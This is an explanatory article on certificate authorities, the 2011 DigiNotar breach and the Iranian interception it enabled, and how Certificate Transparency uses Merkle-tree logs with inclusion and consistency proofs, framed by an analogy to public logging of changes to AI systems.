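# Certificate authority compromises, Certificate Transparency, and public logs of authority over AI

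## How does a browser decide that a website is genuine?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation whose signature web browsers accept as evidence that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. The signed statement is called a certificate, and nearly every secure connection on the web starts with one. In 2011 an intruder at a Dutch CA, DigiNotar, obtained hundreds of false certificates that could be used to impersonate Google and dozens of other sites. The main technical response was Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that lets outsiders see what CAs have signed. Companies that run AI systems hold a similar power, because they can change a deployed model, its instructions or its safeguards mostly out of public view. Whether public logs could expose those decisions too depends on what the logs did for certificates, which in turn depends on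 how certificates work.

When somebody types example.com into a browser, the request passes through machines owned by strangers, such as a café's router and an internet provider's switches. Any of them could answer in example.com's place. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because a browser can have an encrypted connection to an impostor. The browser also needs evidence that the machine at the other end belongs to example.com.

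### Keys, hashes and signatures

The operator of example.com first generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays on the server and a public key that anyone may have. The holder of the private key can sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

Signing relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the data gives an unrelated hash, and nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same one. The hash therefore serves as a fingerprint, and signature schemes generally sign the fingerprint instead of the whole document. For a message *m*, a private key *sk* and the matching public key *pk*:

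verify(sign(*m*, *sk*), *m*, *pk*) = true

If anyone alters *m*, the check fails. The scheme also assumes that nobody without *sk* can produce a value that passes.

A valid signature shows only that the signer held the private key matching *pk*. Anyone can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to example.com, so the browser needs confirmation from someone it already trusts.

### From root to site

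A certificate authority (CA) vouches for a website by signing its certificate. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) uses a formal model that reduces a certificate to seven fields: the issuer, the subject (here example.com), the subject's public key, the type of certificate, a serial number, and the dates its validity starts and ends. The CA signs all seven together.

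Browsers come with a list of root certificates, which hold the public keys of the CAs they trust. The roots' private keys are too valuable for daily use, so CAs keep them in vault-like facilities, as the project site Certificate Transparency explains. CAs use these keys to sign certificates for intermediate CAs, which then sign certificates for websites with their own keys.

Suppose example.com uses Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA. The intermediate YE1 signs the site's certificate, and the root above it, Root YE, has signed YE1's. Root YE is new, so some browsers do not yet include it. Let's Encrypt's *New "Y" Root and Intermediate Hierarchy* describes how an older root, ISRG Root X2, has also signed Root YE, so a browser can follow the chain one step further to a root it does include.

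The browser checks that the name in the certificate matches the name in the address bar, that the dates are current, and that each signature in the chain verifies under the key one level up, ending at a root on its list. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so the browser also checks that the server has the matching private key. During the opening exchange, the server signs fresh data with that key, and the browser verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate.

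### How a CA checks the applicant

Before signing a certificate, the CA must check that the applicant controls the domain. In the most common test at Let's Encrypt, according to its *Challenge Types*, the CA gives the applicant's software a token, the software puts a file containing the token at a set location on the website, and the CA fetches the file. In the main alternative, the applicant puts a value derived from the token into the domain's entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of names. Both tests establish that the applicant controls the domain, but not who the applicant is or whether they are honest.

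When a CA checks that an applicant controls a website, the site may not have a certificate yet, so the CA cannot rely on a secure connection. An attacker who can divert the CA's traffic could then answer in the site's place. CAs therefore repeat the check from several places. The industry's rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, has required at least four remote vantage points since June 2026, each at least 500 km from the others, and requires five from 15 December 2026. At most one of them may fail to confirm the result. The industry is also retiring 11 older methods that relied on weaker signals such as phone calls, emails and physical mail. This change should take full effect by March 2028, according to Google's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods*.

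### Who chooses the roots

The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary association of CAs and software makers, and its rules bind a CA only once the software makers adopt and enforce them. Browser and operating-system makers decide which CAs their software trusts through bodies called root programs. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Google selects roots on the basis of public, verified information and its own continuing reviews. It reserves the right to act at its "sole discretion", and if a CA breaks the rules, Google may remove its root or refuse its new certificates. From September 2027, Chrome will carry at most two roots per CA owner, though exceptions are possible.

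Removing a certificate authority (CA) from a browser's list of trusted CAs is a severe penalty, because few customers will buy certificates that cause browser warnings. But removal is slow and affects the CA's other certificates too, while one bad certificate can do harm within hours. An individual certificate can be revoked instead.

### Revocation, and why many programs skip it

Revoking a certificate means declaring it invalid before its expiry date. The CA does this when, for instance, a thief has stolen the site's private key or the domain check was faulty. The CA/Browser Forum's rules give the CA 24 hours to revoke in those cases and up to five days for a range of lesser faults. The rules impose no requirements on browsers. A note says only that relying parties, meaning the software or people who act on a certificate, "should" check whether it has been revoked.

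For years, browsers usually checked whether a certificate had been revoked by asking the CA live, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Lawrence (2022), in *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge*, explains that Edge followed Chrome in dropping live checks for most certificates because they slow connections down and reveal to the CA which sites a person visits. The CA's servers also fail often enough that a browser would block many legitimate sites if it insisted on an answer. Browsers that did ask therefore generally went ahead when no answer came, which is known as soft-fail. But an attacker who is intercepting traffic with a revoked certificate can block the request, and a soft-fail browser will then accept the certificate. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* reasonably calls soft-fail checking "pointless" against such an attacker.

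On 6 August 2025, Let's Encrypt shut down its service for answering live queries about whether a certificate had been revoked, mainly to protect visitors' privacy. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its height in early 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Let's Encrypt now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead.

Complete revocation lists for all the CAs in Mozilla's program total about 300 MB, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Chrome has therefore shipped its users a hand-picked selection, which by Mozilla's count covered about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has instead downloaded a compressed encoding of every revocation among publicly logged certificates, at about 300 kB a day, which it checks locally. Revocation therefore now works in at least one browser, though it still largely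 fails in much other software.

The industry has also responded by shortening certificate lifetimes. The maximum is now 200 days, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Shorter lifetimes help even when a certificate was issued properly. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), a study of lapsed domain registrations, examined about 33,000 certificates that had outlasted the old registration and whose domains had since been re-registered. Until such a certificate expires or the CA revokes it, whoever holds the old private key may be able to impersonate the new owner.

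### Any authority can vouch for any site

Browsers have no record that the operator of example.com chose Let's Encrypt. By default, they accept a certificate for example.com from any CA that chains to a root on their list. Treitz and Künnemann put the number of root CAs in the hundreds, "each being the single point of failure". A site's security therefore depends on the weakest CA on the list, and its operator gains little by choosing a careful one.

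Choosing a reliable CA does little to protect a website from fraudulent certificates. Suppose there are 200 CAs and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious compromise in a given year. The probability that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If the operator of example.com found a CA that never failed, the probability would still be about 18%, because the other 199 can also sign for example.com. These inputs are invented and real failures are not independent, but the point does not depend on the exact numbers.

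Domain owners have one partial defence, a DNS record called a CAA record that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domain. The Baseline Requirements oblige every CA to check for this record before signing a certificate, but browsers do not check it, so enforcement depends on the issuing CA. CAA helps when an attacker tries to fool an honest CA that the owner never authorised, but not when an intruder controls a CA's signing system or a CA decides to ignore the rule.

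Treitz and Künnemann checked the weakness formally with Tamarin, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. They tested whether a browser accepts a certificate only if the CA had verified its contents. Tamarin found two attacks that break this property. In one, the CA that signs site certificates is corrupt and signs a false one. In the other, a root CA signs a bogus intermediate CA, which then signs the false certificate. The property holds when both attacks are ruled out, so the ordinary system guarantees it only if no CA is corrupt.

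### Reading traffic with a valid certificate

A false certificate is of little use by itself. The impostor also needs a position on the network between the victim and the site. With both, the attack runs as follows:

1. The impostor generates a new key pair and gets some trusted CA to sign a certificate joining the new public key to example.com, perhaps by breaking into the CA or by defeating its domain check. The real site's private key plays no part.
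2. The impostor gets between the victim and the site, for example by running the Wi-Fi network, controlling equipment at an internet provider, or forging DNS answers so that the victim's browser connects to the wrong machine.
3. The victim opens example.com. The impostor's machine replies with the false certificate and its chain. The name matches, the dates are current, and the signatures verify up to a root on the browser's list. The machine then signs the fresh data with the impostor's private key, which does match the public key in the certificate.
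4. The browser and the impostor's machine agree on encryption keys. No warning appears.
5. The impostor's machine opens a second, ordinary connection to the real example.com and relays everything in both directions, decrypting each message and encrypting it again on the way.

The victim sees the real site with their own account and messages, and the impostor's connection looks to the site like a normal visitor's. The impostor can read passwords and mail, copy the cookies that keep the victim logged in, and alter pages. At the third step, the major browsers now also check for evidence that the CA submitted the certificate to public logs, which no browser did in 2011.

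The certificate in this attack is also evidence against the CA. Only the CA's key could have made its signature, so anyone who has a copy and knows that example.com never asked for it can show whose key signed it. Treitz and Künnemann prove that if an outside validator sees the certificate and knows the truth about the domain, the signatures and the public register of intermediates are enough to assign blame to the right CA. Their example of a validator is a user who phones the website's owner and compares fingerprints, though they concede that nobody could do this in practice for every connection.

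A signature proves that an authority acted, but only to those who have a copy of what it signed. In the attack above, the impostor sends the false certificate to the victim's browser, which has no reason to keep or report it. Neither the operator of example.com nor Let's Encrypt ever receives it. If the impostor broke into the CA that issued it, even that CA may not know it exists. The 24-hour deadline for revocation does not start until the CA learns of the problem, and a root program cannot punish a misissuance that nobody has reported.

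## What happened at DigiNotar, and why did it go unseen?

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It sold website certificates that browsers worldwide accepted. It also issued certificates for digital signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for the Dutch state, which relied on them for citizens' logins, vehicle registration and property records. In 2011 it belonged to VASCO, a maker of security tokens.

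Most of what outsiders know about the breach comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. The Dutch interior ministry took over the inquiry within days. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011) gave preliminary findings after less than a week's work. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave the full account a year later, drawing on about 400 disk images from 265 machines. Where the two reports differ, the later one is usually the better source, though some of its evidence comes from machines the intruder had controlled.

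### From a public web server to the signing keys

DigiNotar's signing keys appeared well protected. Staff needed door cards, a hand scan and a PIN to enter the locked inner room that housed the CA servers. The private keys were in a hardware security module, a device that signs data on request and never releases a key unencrypted. The module would use a key only after an employee had inserted a smartcard and typed a PIN. A firewall separated the network's 24 segments, and the segment with the CA servers had no direct route to the internet.

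The intruder bypassed all this by coming in over the network. On 17 June 2011 they broke into two public web servers that ran an outdated version of the website-management program DotNetNuke with known security holes, and installed scripts for moving files in and out. One of these servers held a file with the username and password for a database in the office network, and the firewall allowed connections from the web server to that database. The intruder very probably used that password. By 29 June they were tunnelling remote-desktop sessions out of the office network through a port meant for secure web traffic. On 1 July they reached the network segment with the CA servers. How they crossed that last boundary is unknown, because Fox-IT never examined the workstation where the first suspicious activity appeared.

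Once there, the intruder needed only one username and password to open every CA server, Prins reported, because all of them belonged to a single Windows domain, a group of machines that share administrator accounts. The password was also weak enough to find by trial and error. DigiNotar ran eight main CA servers for clients as different as the Dutch bar association, a taxi-licensing project and the state, but the separation between them gave no protection against anyone with that password. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, although such software normally detects some of the tools the intruder used.

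Hoogstraaten and colleagues count all eight CA servers as compromised in their summary but name only six in their detailed list. The discrepancy matters little for the question of trust, since the same administrator rights covered the other two.

The smartcards should still have stopped the intruder, because a server cannot sign anything without an active key, and the cards were designed to require a person's presence to activate one. DigiNotar had no records of when its cards had been in use. But several of its CAs had been signing new revocation lists automatically throughout the period, so their keys must have been left active.

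The intruder spent about a week learning the CA software. At 13:05 on 10 July they succeeded, with a certificate for *.google.com, where the asterisk stands for any Google subdomain. The servers' logs contain four batches:

| Date | CA server | Rogue certificates logged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Relation-CA | 85 |
| 10 July | Public-CA | 198 |
| 18 July | Public-CA | 124 |
| 20 July | Public-CA | 124 |

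These add up to the 531 certificates usually quoted. DigiNotar said that the last batch was an accidental repeat of the one before, and that the company had already taken measures to keep those certificates from getting out.

The 531 certificates share only 53 names. Seven of these names imitate other CAs, such as "VeriSign Root CA", though none of the rogue certificates that Fox-IT recovered was marked as able to sign further certificates. The other 46 take the form of web addresses, including ones for Facebook, Twitter, Skype, Yahoo's login page, Microsoft's update service, the anonymity network Tor, and the CIA, MI6 and Mossad. *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, mentions false certificates for "hundreds of websites", but that seems to be the number of certificates, not sites.

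### Discovery and silence

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with the customer records in its back office. The test had been out of order until staff fixed it on 19 July, when it immediately found certificates that no customer had ordered.

The company revoked 128 certificates that day, another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. It brought in an outside security firm, which reported on 27 July that the intruder had come in through DotNetNuke and compromised at least one CA server. On 28 July staff discovered that someone at an Iranian internet address had been checking the status of a rogue certificate for Yahoo's login page. Even so, by the end of the month DigiNotar believed it had contained the breach. It made no public announcement, and it did not formally report the intrusion to the police until 5 September.

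DigiNotar revoked 332 certificates in three rounds, the same number of rogue certificates that Hoogstraaten and colleagues later found in the CA databases. So DigiNotar seems to have revoked every rogue certificate still in its databases and missed the ones the intruder had deleted.

Outside checks did not correct this. In a statement of 30 August, which a reader copied beneath Mozilla's announcement of the breach, VASCO claimed that external security auditors had concluded in July that all the fraudulent certificates were revoked. Prins notes that the July report came from the firm that regularly audited DigiNotar and tested its defences. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, had also registered DigiNotar to issue legally binding signatures, the state had accredited it for government certificates, and browser makers had accepted its root. Despite these audits and approvals, its public servers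 ran unpatched software and its CA servers had a weak password. There may also have been an earlier warning. The security company F-Secure reported signs that someone had broken into DigiNotar's website in May 2009, though Prins had not yet followed this up in detail.

DigiNotar's silence probably did more harm than the break-in. Mass interception of Iranian users' traffic began on 4 August, 16 days after the company discovered the break-in. Mozilla heard of the problem on 29 August and released a corrected Firefox the next day. An announcement in July would have left time to protect most users of up-to-date browsers before the interception started.

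### Three hundred thousand addresses

A *.google.com certificate, issued on 10 July and valid for two years, caused the damage. It was one of the certificates missing from DigiNotar's databases.

The evidence that the certificate was used comes from browsers' live revocation checks. DigiNotar's server logged the certificate serial number and source address of each request. The log has three requests for this certificate on 30 July, all from an address that had also connected to one of the hijacked web servers. Requests rose sharply from about three in the morning on 4 August. By the evening of 29 August, when DigiNotar revoked the certificate, the server had received 654,313 requests from 298,140 different addresses.

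The figure of 300,000 victims comes from this count, and it is only a rough guide. A household or office can share one address, and one person can use several. Old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 did not make these requests, so their users were not counted.

About 95% of the requests came from Iran, according to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, slightly below the 99% of addresses in the interim report. The addresses outside Iran belonged mainly to Tor exits, proxies and virtual private networks, which people in Iran could use to get around censorship. These users were also affected, although equipment that intercepted traffic on Iranian networks should not have been able to touch connections inside an encrypted tunnel. But a computer using such a tunnel may still look up google.com through a local DNS server. Fox-IT therefore thinks the attacker most likely flooded DNS servers with forged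 answers, which the servers stored and passed on until they expired. This would also explain why the number of requests repeatedly rose and then suddenly fell. The explanation remains an inference because nobody outside Iran examined the DNS servers.

The revocation check did not protect the victims because DigiNotar's server replied "good" to all 654,313 requests. Under the standard of the time, that was the normal reply for a serial number the server did not recognise. The log of these requests also held the clearest evidence of the attack, because it showed hundreds of thousands of requests for a serial number that matched no customer. Fox-IT later advised CAs to look for this pattern, which DigiNotar apparently had not been doing.

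The attacker could also use access to a victim's Gmail to reset passwords at Facebook and Twitter. Fox-IT had no data on how much the attacker used this access. An Iranian who commented on Mozilla's announcement feared prison and torture.

ENISA describes two months of eavesdropping, but the log supports a little under four weeks of mass interception with the Google certificate. The log also contains 545 requests, starting on 10 July, for eight other unknown serial numbers, none of which Fox-IT could match to a certificate. Those requests could be traces of smaller attacks or just the attacker's tests.

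### The warning in Chrome

On 28 August a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted on Google's Gmail help forum that Chrome was blocking Gmail because of an invalid certificate. Other users soon reported the same thing. Germany's government computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

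The usual explanation is that Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites were allowed to use, and the documents from that summer support it. ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a 4 May post on the blog of the Google engineer Adam Langley, describes a plan to introduce this check, called key pinning, starting with Chrome 13. The browser would first check a certificate chain in the usual way. For most Google sites, it would then hash each public key in the chain and compare the hashes with a short list, which included keys belonging to VeriSign, Equifax, GeoTrust and Google. If none matched, the connection would fail. A DigiNotar chain would pass the ordinary check, because DigiNotar was a trusted CA, but fail the extra one.

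Google's *New Chromium security features, June 2011* (2011) confirmed pinning for Gmail, and its *Stable Channel Update* (2011) dates the general release of Chrome 13 to 2 August, two days before the mass interception began. Fox-IT attributes the warning to pinning. Chris Palmer, who worked on Chrome's security, also wrote in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* (2011) that "it was certificate pinning that uncovered this whole mess". He adds that Chrome gave users no way to click past the error. That may have mattered a good deal, since people tend to dismiss warnings when they can, and being locked out of a mailbox tends to make them complain.

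It is less clear why 24 days passed before anyone posted about it. One reason may be that few of the victims had Chrome. Several commenters on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) complained that US export rules prevented them from downloading or updating it in Iran. Another commenter used a Firefox extension that reports changes in a site's certificate. For weeks it had given many warnings about Google's sites, and the commenter had attributed them to Google's use of many certificates at once. There is no evidence that any of those certificates was false, but without a list of the right keys, the extension could not have told a false certificate from a routine change.

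Google was unusually well placed to make such a list because it ran both the browser and the websites and knew which CAs it used. Other sites had to ask to be included. Langley invited the operators of large, high-security sites to contact him, and by early September Chrome had pins for the Tor Project too. This could not work for millions of sites. A draft standard by Evans, also of Chrome's security team, describes built-in pins as effective but says the approach "does not scale".

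Palmer and Evans (2011), in *Certificate Pinning via HSTS*, proposed that each site send browsers a list of its own keys, which the browsers would enforce on later visits. A site can lock out its own visitors this way, a danger that Langley, according to Palmer, called a "foot cannon". If a site tells browsers to accept only one key for a year and loses control of that key after six months, those browsers will refuse to connect until the year is up.

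The attack was discovered because the attacker targeted one of the very few companies whose sites had this protection. An ordinary browser would have shown no warning for the rogue Facebook, Yahoo or Skype certificates, and if the attacker had used only those, the interception might have gone on much longer. Smaller attacks of this kind may also have gone unnoticed.

### Why nobody could list the false certificates

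DigiNotar could not produce a full list of the rogue certificates because the records were on machines that the intruder controlled. With a full list, browser makers could have blocked only those certificates, without affecting DigiNotar's other customers.

Each CA server kept a log of signing events and a database of the certificates it had issued. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found 531 rogue certificates in the logs but only 332 in the databases, so somebody had deleted entries. Investigators recovered one more, the Google certificate, only because a user had posted it online. Fox-IT also restored a deleted file that contained its serial number. Investigators knew the other 198 only by name, because the logs did not record serial numbers, and a CA needs the serial number to revoke a certificate.

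On four servers, Fox-IT also found 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate. Two of these numbers were on the server that issued certificates for the Dutch government. Software errors or abandoned requests might explain some of them, but DigiNotar revoked them all as a precaution.

Even the figure of 531 is a minimum. Fox-IT identified the rogue certificates by their odd names, such as the CIA's, which a Dutch CA had no reason to certify. A false certificate in the name of an ordinary Dutch customer would have looked like the genuine ones. The logs also had gaps, including six and a half hours on Public-CA just after the first batches and about eight hours on the government server on 2 July. The intruder could also have backed up the records, issued more certificates and restored the backup, leaving no trace. In September 2011 Prins wrote that there was "no indication" of further certificates,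 but the final report says that a clean log was no evidence that nothing had happened, because the intruder could alter the logs.

The software may also have been able to make a certificate that differed from a genuine one only in its key, with the same serial number and dates. In that case, even a certificate that appeared to date from before the break-in could be a forgery, and nobody could revoke the copy without also revoking the original. Fox-IT concluded that certificates from the affected CAs could no longer be trusted, except those from a CA serving electronic payments in shops. According to DigiNotar, that CA's smartcard had been in a vault throughout.

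On 1 September, at Fox-IT's suggestion, DigiNotar reversed the default on its status server so that it replied "revoked" for any serial number not in the back-office records. This covered the unknown certificates too, but only for browsers that checked with the server and got a reply. Staff had earlier revoked the Google certificate, which had no entry in the database, by creating a second certificate with the same serial number and revoking that one.

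Fox-IT advised other CAs to keep logs on a separate machine, behind a gateway that lets data through in only one direction. That would have saved the evidence, but only DigiNotar could have read it, and the company had kept quiet about the evidence it found in July.

### Removal and bankruptcy

Browser makers acted without waiting for the investigation. On 29 August, Nightingale (2011) announced in *Fraudulent *.google.com Certificate* that Firefox would stop trusting DigiNotar's root because the extent of the misissuance was unclear. The same day, Google said that Chrome would block DigiNotar's certificates and that DigiNotar had never had permission to issue any for Google's domains (SiliconANGLE, 2011). Microsoft announced a similar update, according to HKCERT's *DigiNotar CA security breach resulting in issuance of fake certificates*.

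DigiNotar also issued certificates for the Dutch government under a separate root that belonged to the state, and the state asked Mozilla to keep trusting them. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla wrote in the comments on the announcement that there was no evidence of a problem with these certificates and that the government had given assurances, but he said he had doubts. On 2 September Fox-IT found that the intruder had breached the server for those certificates. The next day the government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and put its own director in charge of the company's operations. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then dropped it.

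Revoking the certificates took much longer. The server for government certificates and legal signatures had nearly 24,000 certificates in its database, some of them expired, and the services that depended on them presumably needed replacements first. DigiNotar revoked them on 28 September and most of its remaining public certificates on 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept its own for longer, after adding other safeguards and accepting a risk it considered minimal. Fox-IT could not shut down two machines to copy their disks because they were too important to the tax and customs service.

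By then DigiNotar had gone out of business. OPTA ended its registration on 14 September, the company filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day, just over three weeks after the post on the Gmail forum.

### Comodo and the question of a common attacker

Several readers of Mozilla's announcement asked why browsers still trusted Comodo, a larger CA through which an intruder had also obtained false certificates in March 2011. Other readers answered that Comodo had noticed within hours, revoked the certificates, and told browser makers and the affected sites itself. If that is right, the difference in treatment was reasonable, because browser makers knew which certificates to block in Comodo's case but not in DigiNotar's.

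The same person may have been behind both the Comodo and DigiNotar breaches. A script on one of DigiNotar's CA servers contained a boastful message with the Persian phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader", which had also turned up after the Comodo breach. This alone is weak evidence, because an imitator could have copied the phrase. There is better evidence from someone calling themselves ComodoHacker, who posted a program online that they had signed with the private key of the false Google certificate. That person must have either broken into DigiNotar or dealt with whoever did. The link to Comodo still depends on the phrase and the name the person chose.

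The evidence of the DigiNotar intruder's location is firmer. They normally hid behind proxy servers, but on 24 July they connected to a hijacked web server directly, apparently by mistake, and corrected the error five seconds later. The address belonged to a home-type broadband line in Iran and had also been used to check the false Yahoo certificate. Fox-IT gave the addresses to the Dutch police. None of this settles whether the intruder worked for the Iranian state, as many people suspected at the time. A later security textbook, Packt's *Rogue CAs*, says the real source of the attack "was never disclosed".

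## How does a public log show that nothing has been removed or rewritten?

DigiNotar's records were poor evidence because nobody outside the company could read them and the intruder could delete entries. On 22 November 2011, less than three months after the breach became public, Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed a record without those weaknesses in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*. They wanted to make it "impossible (or at least very difficult)" for a CA to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. Website operators would submit their certificates to logs that anyone could read. Browsers would reject certificates without evidence that they had been logged, and domain owners would watch the logs for certificates they had not requested. Laurie, Langley and their colleague Emilia Kasper developed this into a full specification, *Certificate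 Transparency*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2013 as RFC 6962.

Under this design, a CA can issue a certificate without anyone's permission. A log accepts any certificate that chains to a root on its list, a requirement that keeps out spam and lets readers trace each entry to a CA. The log's operator does not judge whether the certificate is legitimate. Langley gave the reason in a November 2011 blog post, also titled *Certificate Transparency*. A site often has several valid certificates in use at once, and only the site really knows which ones they are. The Firefox user who saw weeks of warnings about Google's certificates had run into this problem. Publishing every certificate lets the site check for itself which ones are legitimate.

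### Rival proposals

A 2014 article by Laurie, also called *Certificate Transparency*, lists the constraints that Chrome's engineers had set themselves. Live revocation checks had shown that a browser could not wait for a third party's answer before loading a page. The scheme had to work for every site without requiring the whole web to switch over on a fixed date. It also should not add another party that everyone has to trust, or ask users to interpret warnings.

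The rival proposals all had trouble with these constraints. Pins sent by sites could lock visitors out, and they gave a browser no protection on its first visit. DANE would have put a site's keys in its DNS entry, protected by signatures. This moves trust from CAs to the companies that register domain names, whose security record Laurie considered worse, and at least 4% of client machines could not fetch the signed records. Convergence would have had browsers ask "notaries", servers elsewhere on the network, whether they saw the same certificate. Langley objected in ImperialViolet's *Why not Convergence?* (2011) that 99.99% of Chrome users would keep the default notaries, so Google would end up running them and Chrome would be reporting its users' browsing to Google. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, proposed Sovereign Keys, which was the most similar to CT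 and partly inspired it. Each domain owner would have registered a long-term key on append-only "timeline servers" and used it to sign the site's everyday keys. But owners would have had another key to look after, and browsers would have had to query the timeline servers.

*Evolving the Web Public Key Infrastructure* (Tschofenig and Lear, 2013) compared nine proposals and listed prevention as a benefit of every one except CT, for which it listed only detection. But CT requires almost no work from site owners, because their CA can do the logging for them. That was probably a good trade, because a stronger scheme that few sites used would have left most of the web as exposed as before. Langley pointed out that few sites had adopted even an easy opt-in protection against attackers who strip the encryption from a connection.

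### A tree of eight certificates

RFC 6962 arranges a log as a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets a reader check that the log is append-only with a few dozen hashes at most. The simplest alternative is to download the whole log every day and compare it with the previous day's copy, which works but wastes a great deal of bandwidth and storage.

Take a log with eight certificates, numbered 0 to 7. The log first hashes each certificate to get a leaf hash. It then hashes the leaf hashes in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root hash. (This is unrelated to the root certificates in a browser.)

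```
                     R8
                /          \
          N0123              N4567
         /     \            /     \
      N01      N23       N45      N67
     /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
    L0  L1   L2  L3    L4  L5   L6  L7
```

There are two formulas, one for leaves and one for everything above them:

leaf = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte output, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. An entry consists of the certificate's contents and the time the log accepted it. Changing one letter of certificate 5 changes L5, N45, N4567 and the root, R8. The 32-byte root hash therefore fixes the contents and order of all eight entries.

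The prefixes keep leaves and nodes from being confused. Without them, N01 would be the plain hash of L0 and L1 joined together. Someone could present that joined 64-byte string as a log entry, and its leaf hash would also be N01. By doing the same across the tree, they could make a list of four entries with the same root as the list of eight certificates. With the prefixes, the input for a leaf always starts with a different byte from the input for a node, so a match between the two would require a collision in SHA-256. A 64-byte string would hardly pass for a certificate anyway, but it is better if the proofs do not depend on that.

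The number of entries in a real log is rarely a power of two. RFC 6962 therefore splits a list of *n* entries after the first *k*, where *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*, and then splits each part by the same rule. For example, seven entries split into four and three. The number of entries determines the shape of the tree, so any two people with the same list will compute the same root.

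At regular intervals, the log's operator signs a tree head, which contains the root hash, the number of entries and the time. If a signed tree head does not match the log's entries, the reader has signed evidence of the error, which the operator cannot plausibly disown.

### Showing that entry 5 is in the log

Suppose someone has certificate 5, with its timestamp, and the signed tree head for all eight entries. To find out whether the certificate is in the log, they do not need the other seven. They need three hashes: L4, N67 and N0123. These make up the inclusion proof, and the check has four steps:

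1. L5 = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry 5)
2. N45 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
3. N4567 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
4. R8 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N0123 ‖ N4567)

If the last result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the log. The reader can accept the three hashes from anyone, including the log's operator, because false hashes would not produce the signed root. To fake a proof for a missing certificate, a forger would have to find hashes that combine with it to give R8, and nobody knows how to do that for SHA-256.

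The proof also establishes the certificate's position. The certificate is entry 5, which is 101 in binary. Read from right to left, each 1 means that the supplied hash goes on the left and each 0 means that it goes on the right, which gives the order used above. If someone claimed that the certificate was entry 4, the check would fail with the same three hashes.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a tree of 16 entries needs four hashes, and one for a tree of 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, needs 30. At 32 bytes each, those 30 hashes take up 960 bytes. The leaf hashes of such a log would take up about 34 GB, not counting the certificates.

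### Showing that the old entries are still there

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in one version of the log. A consistency proof shows that a later version still contains everything in an earlier one.

Suppose a reader saved the signed tree head when the log had only four entries. Its root, R4, was the hash over entries 0 to 3, which is the value marked N0123 in the larger tree. The log now has eight entries and a new signed root, R8. The consistency proof is a single hash, N4567, and the reader checks that

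SHA-256(0x01 ‖ R4 ‖ N4567) = R8

If this holds, the new log starts with exactly the same four entries in the same order.

Suppose the operator has since deleted or altered entry 2. The left half of the new tree then has a different hash, and the operator has computed the new root from that hash. But the reader still has the old R4, so the operator would need a value that combines with R4 to give the new root. Finding one would mean breaking the hash function.

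The calculation is a little longer when the old size is not a power of two. For example, a proof that a log grew from three entries to eight needs L2, L3, N01 and N4567. The reader first combines N01 and L2, which should give the old root, and then uses all four hashes to compute the new one. A consistency proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* + 1 hashes, rounding the logarithm up, so the limit for 2³⁰ entries is 31.

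At DigiNotar, 199 of the 531 rogue certificates in the signing logs were missing from the company's databases. If the databases had been Merkle trees and someone outside the company had saved a signed root after the first batches on 10 July, the next consistency check would have exposed the deletions. Recovering the certificates would still have required a full copy of the log, because nobody can work out a certificate from its hash.

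### One certificate from request to discovery

Suppose Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls example.com, then issues a new certificate for the domain on a Monday at 09:00.

The first difficulty is that the finished certificate should contain the log's signature as evidence of logging, but that signature has to cover the certificate. As Langley wrote in notes for a 2012 talk, also titled *Certificate Transparency*, "a hash cannot include itself". Let's Encrypt therefore begins with a precertificate, which has all the contents of the planned certificate plus a "poison" extension, an extra field that browsers do not understand. The CA marks this field as critical, so any software that does not understand it must reject the certificate, and nobody can use a precertificate to run a website.

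RFC 6962 treats a CA's signature on a precertificate as a binding statement that the CA intends to issue the certificate. A CA that signs a precertificate for the wrong applicant is therefore as much at fault as if it had issued the certificate itself. Without this rule, a CA could respond to any suspicious log entry by claiming that it had never issued the final certificate.

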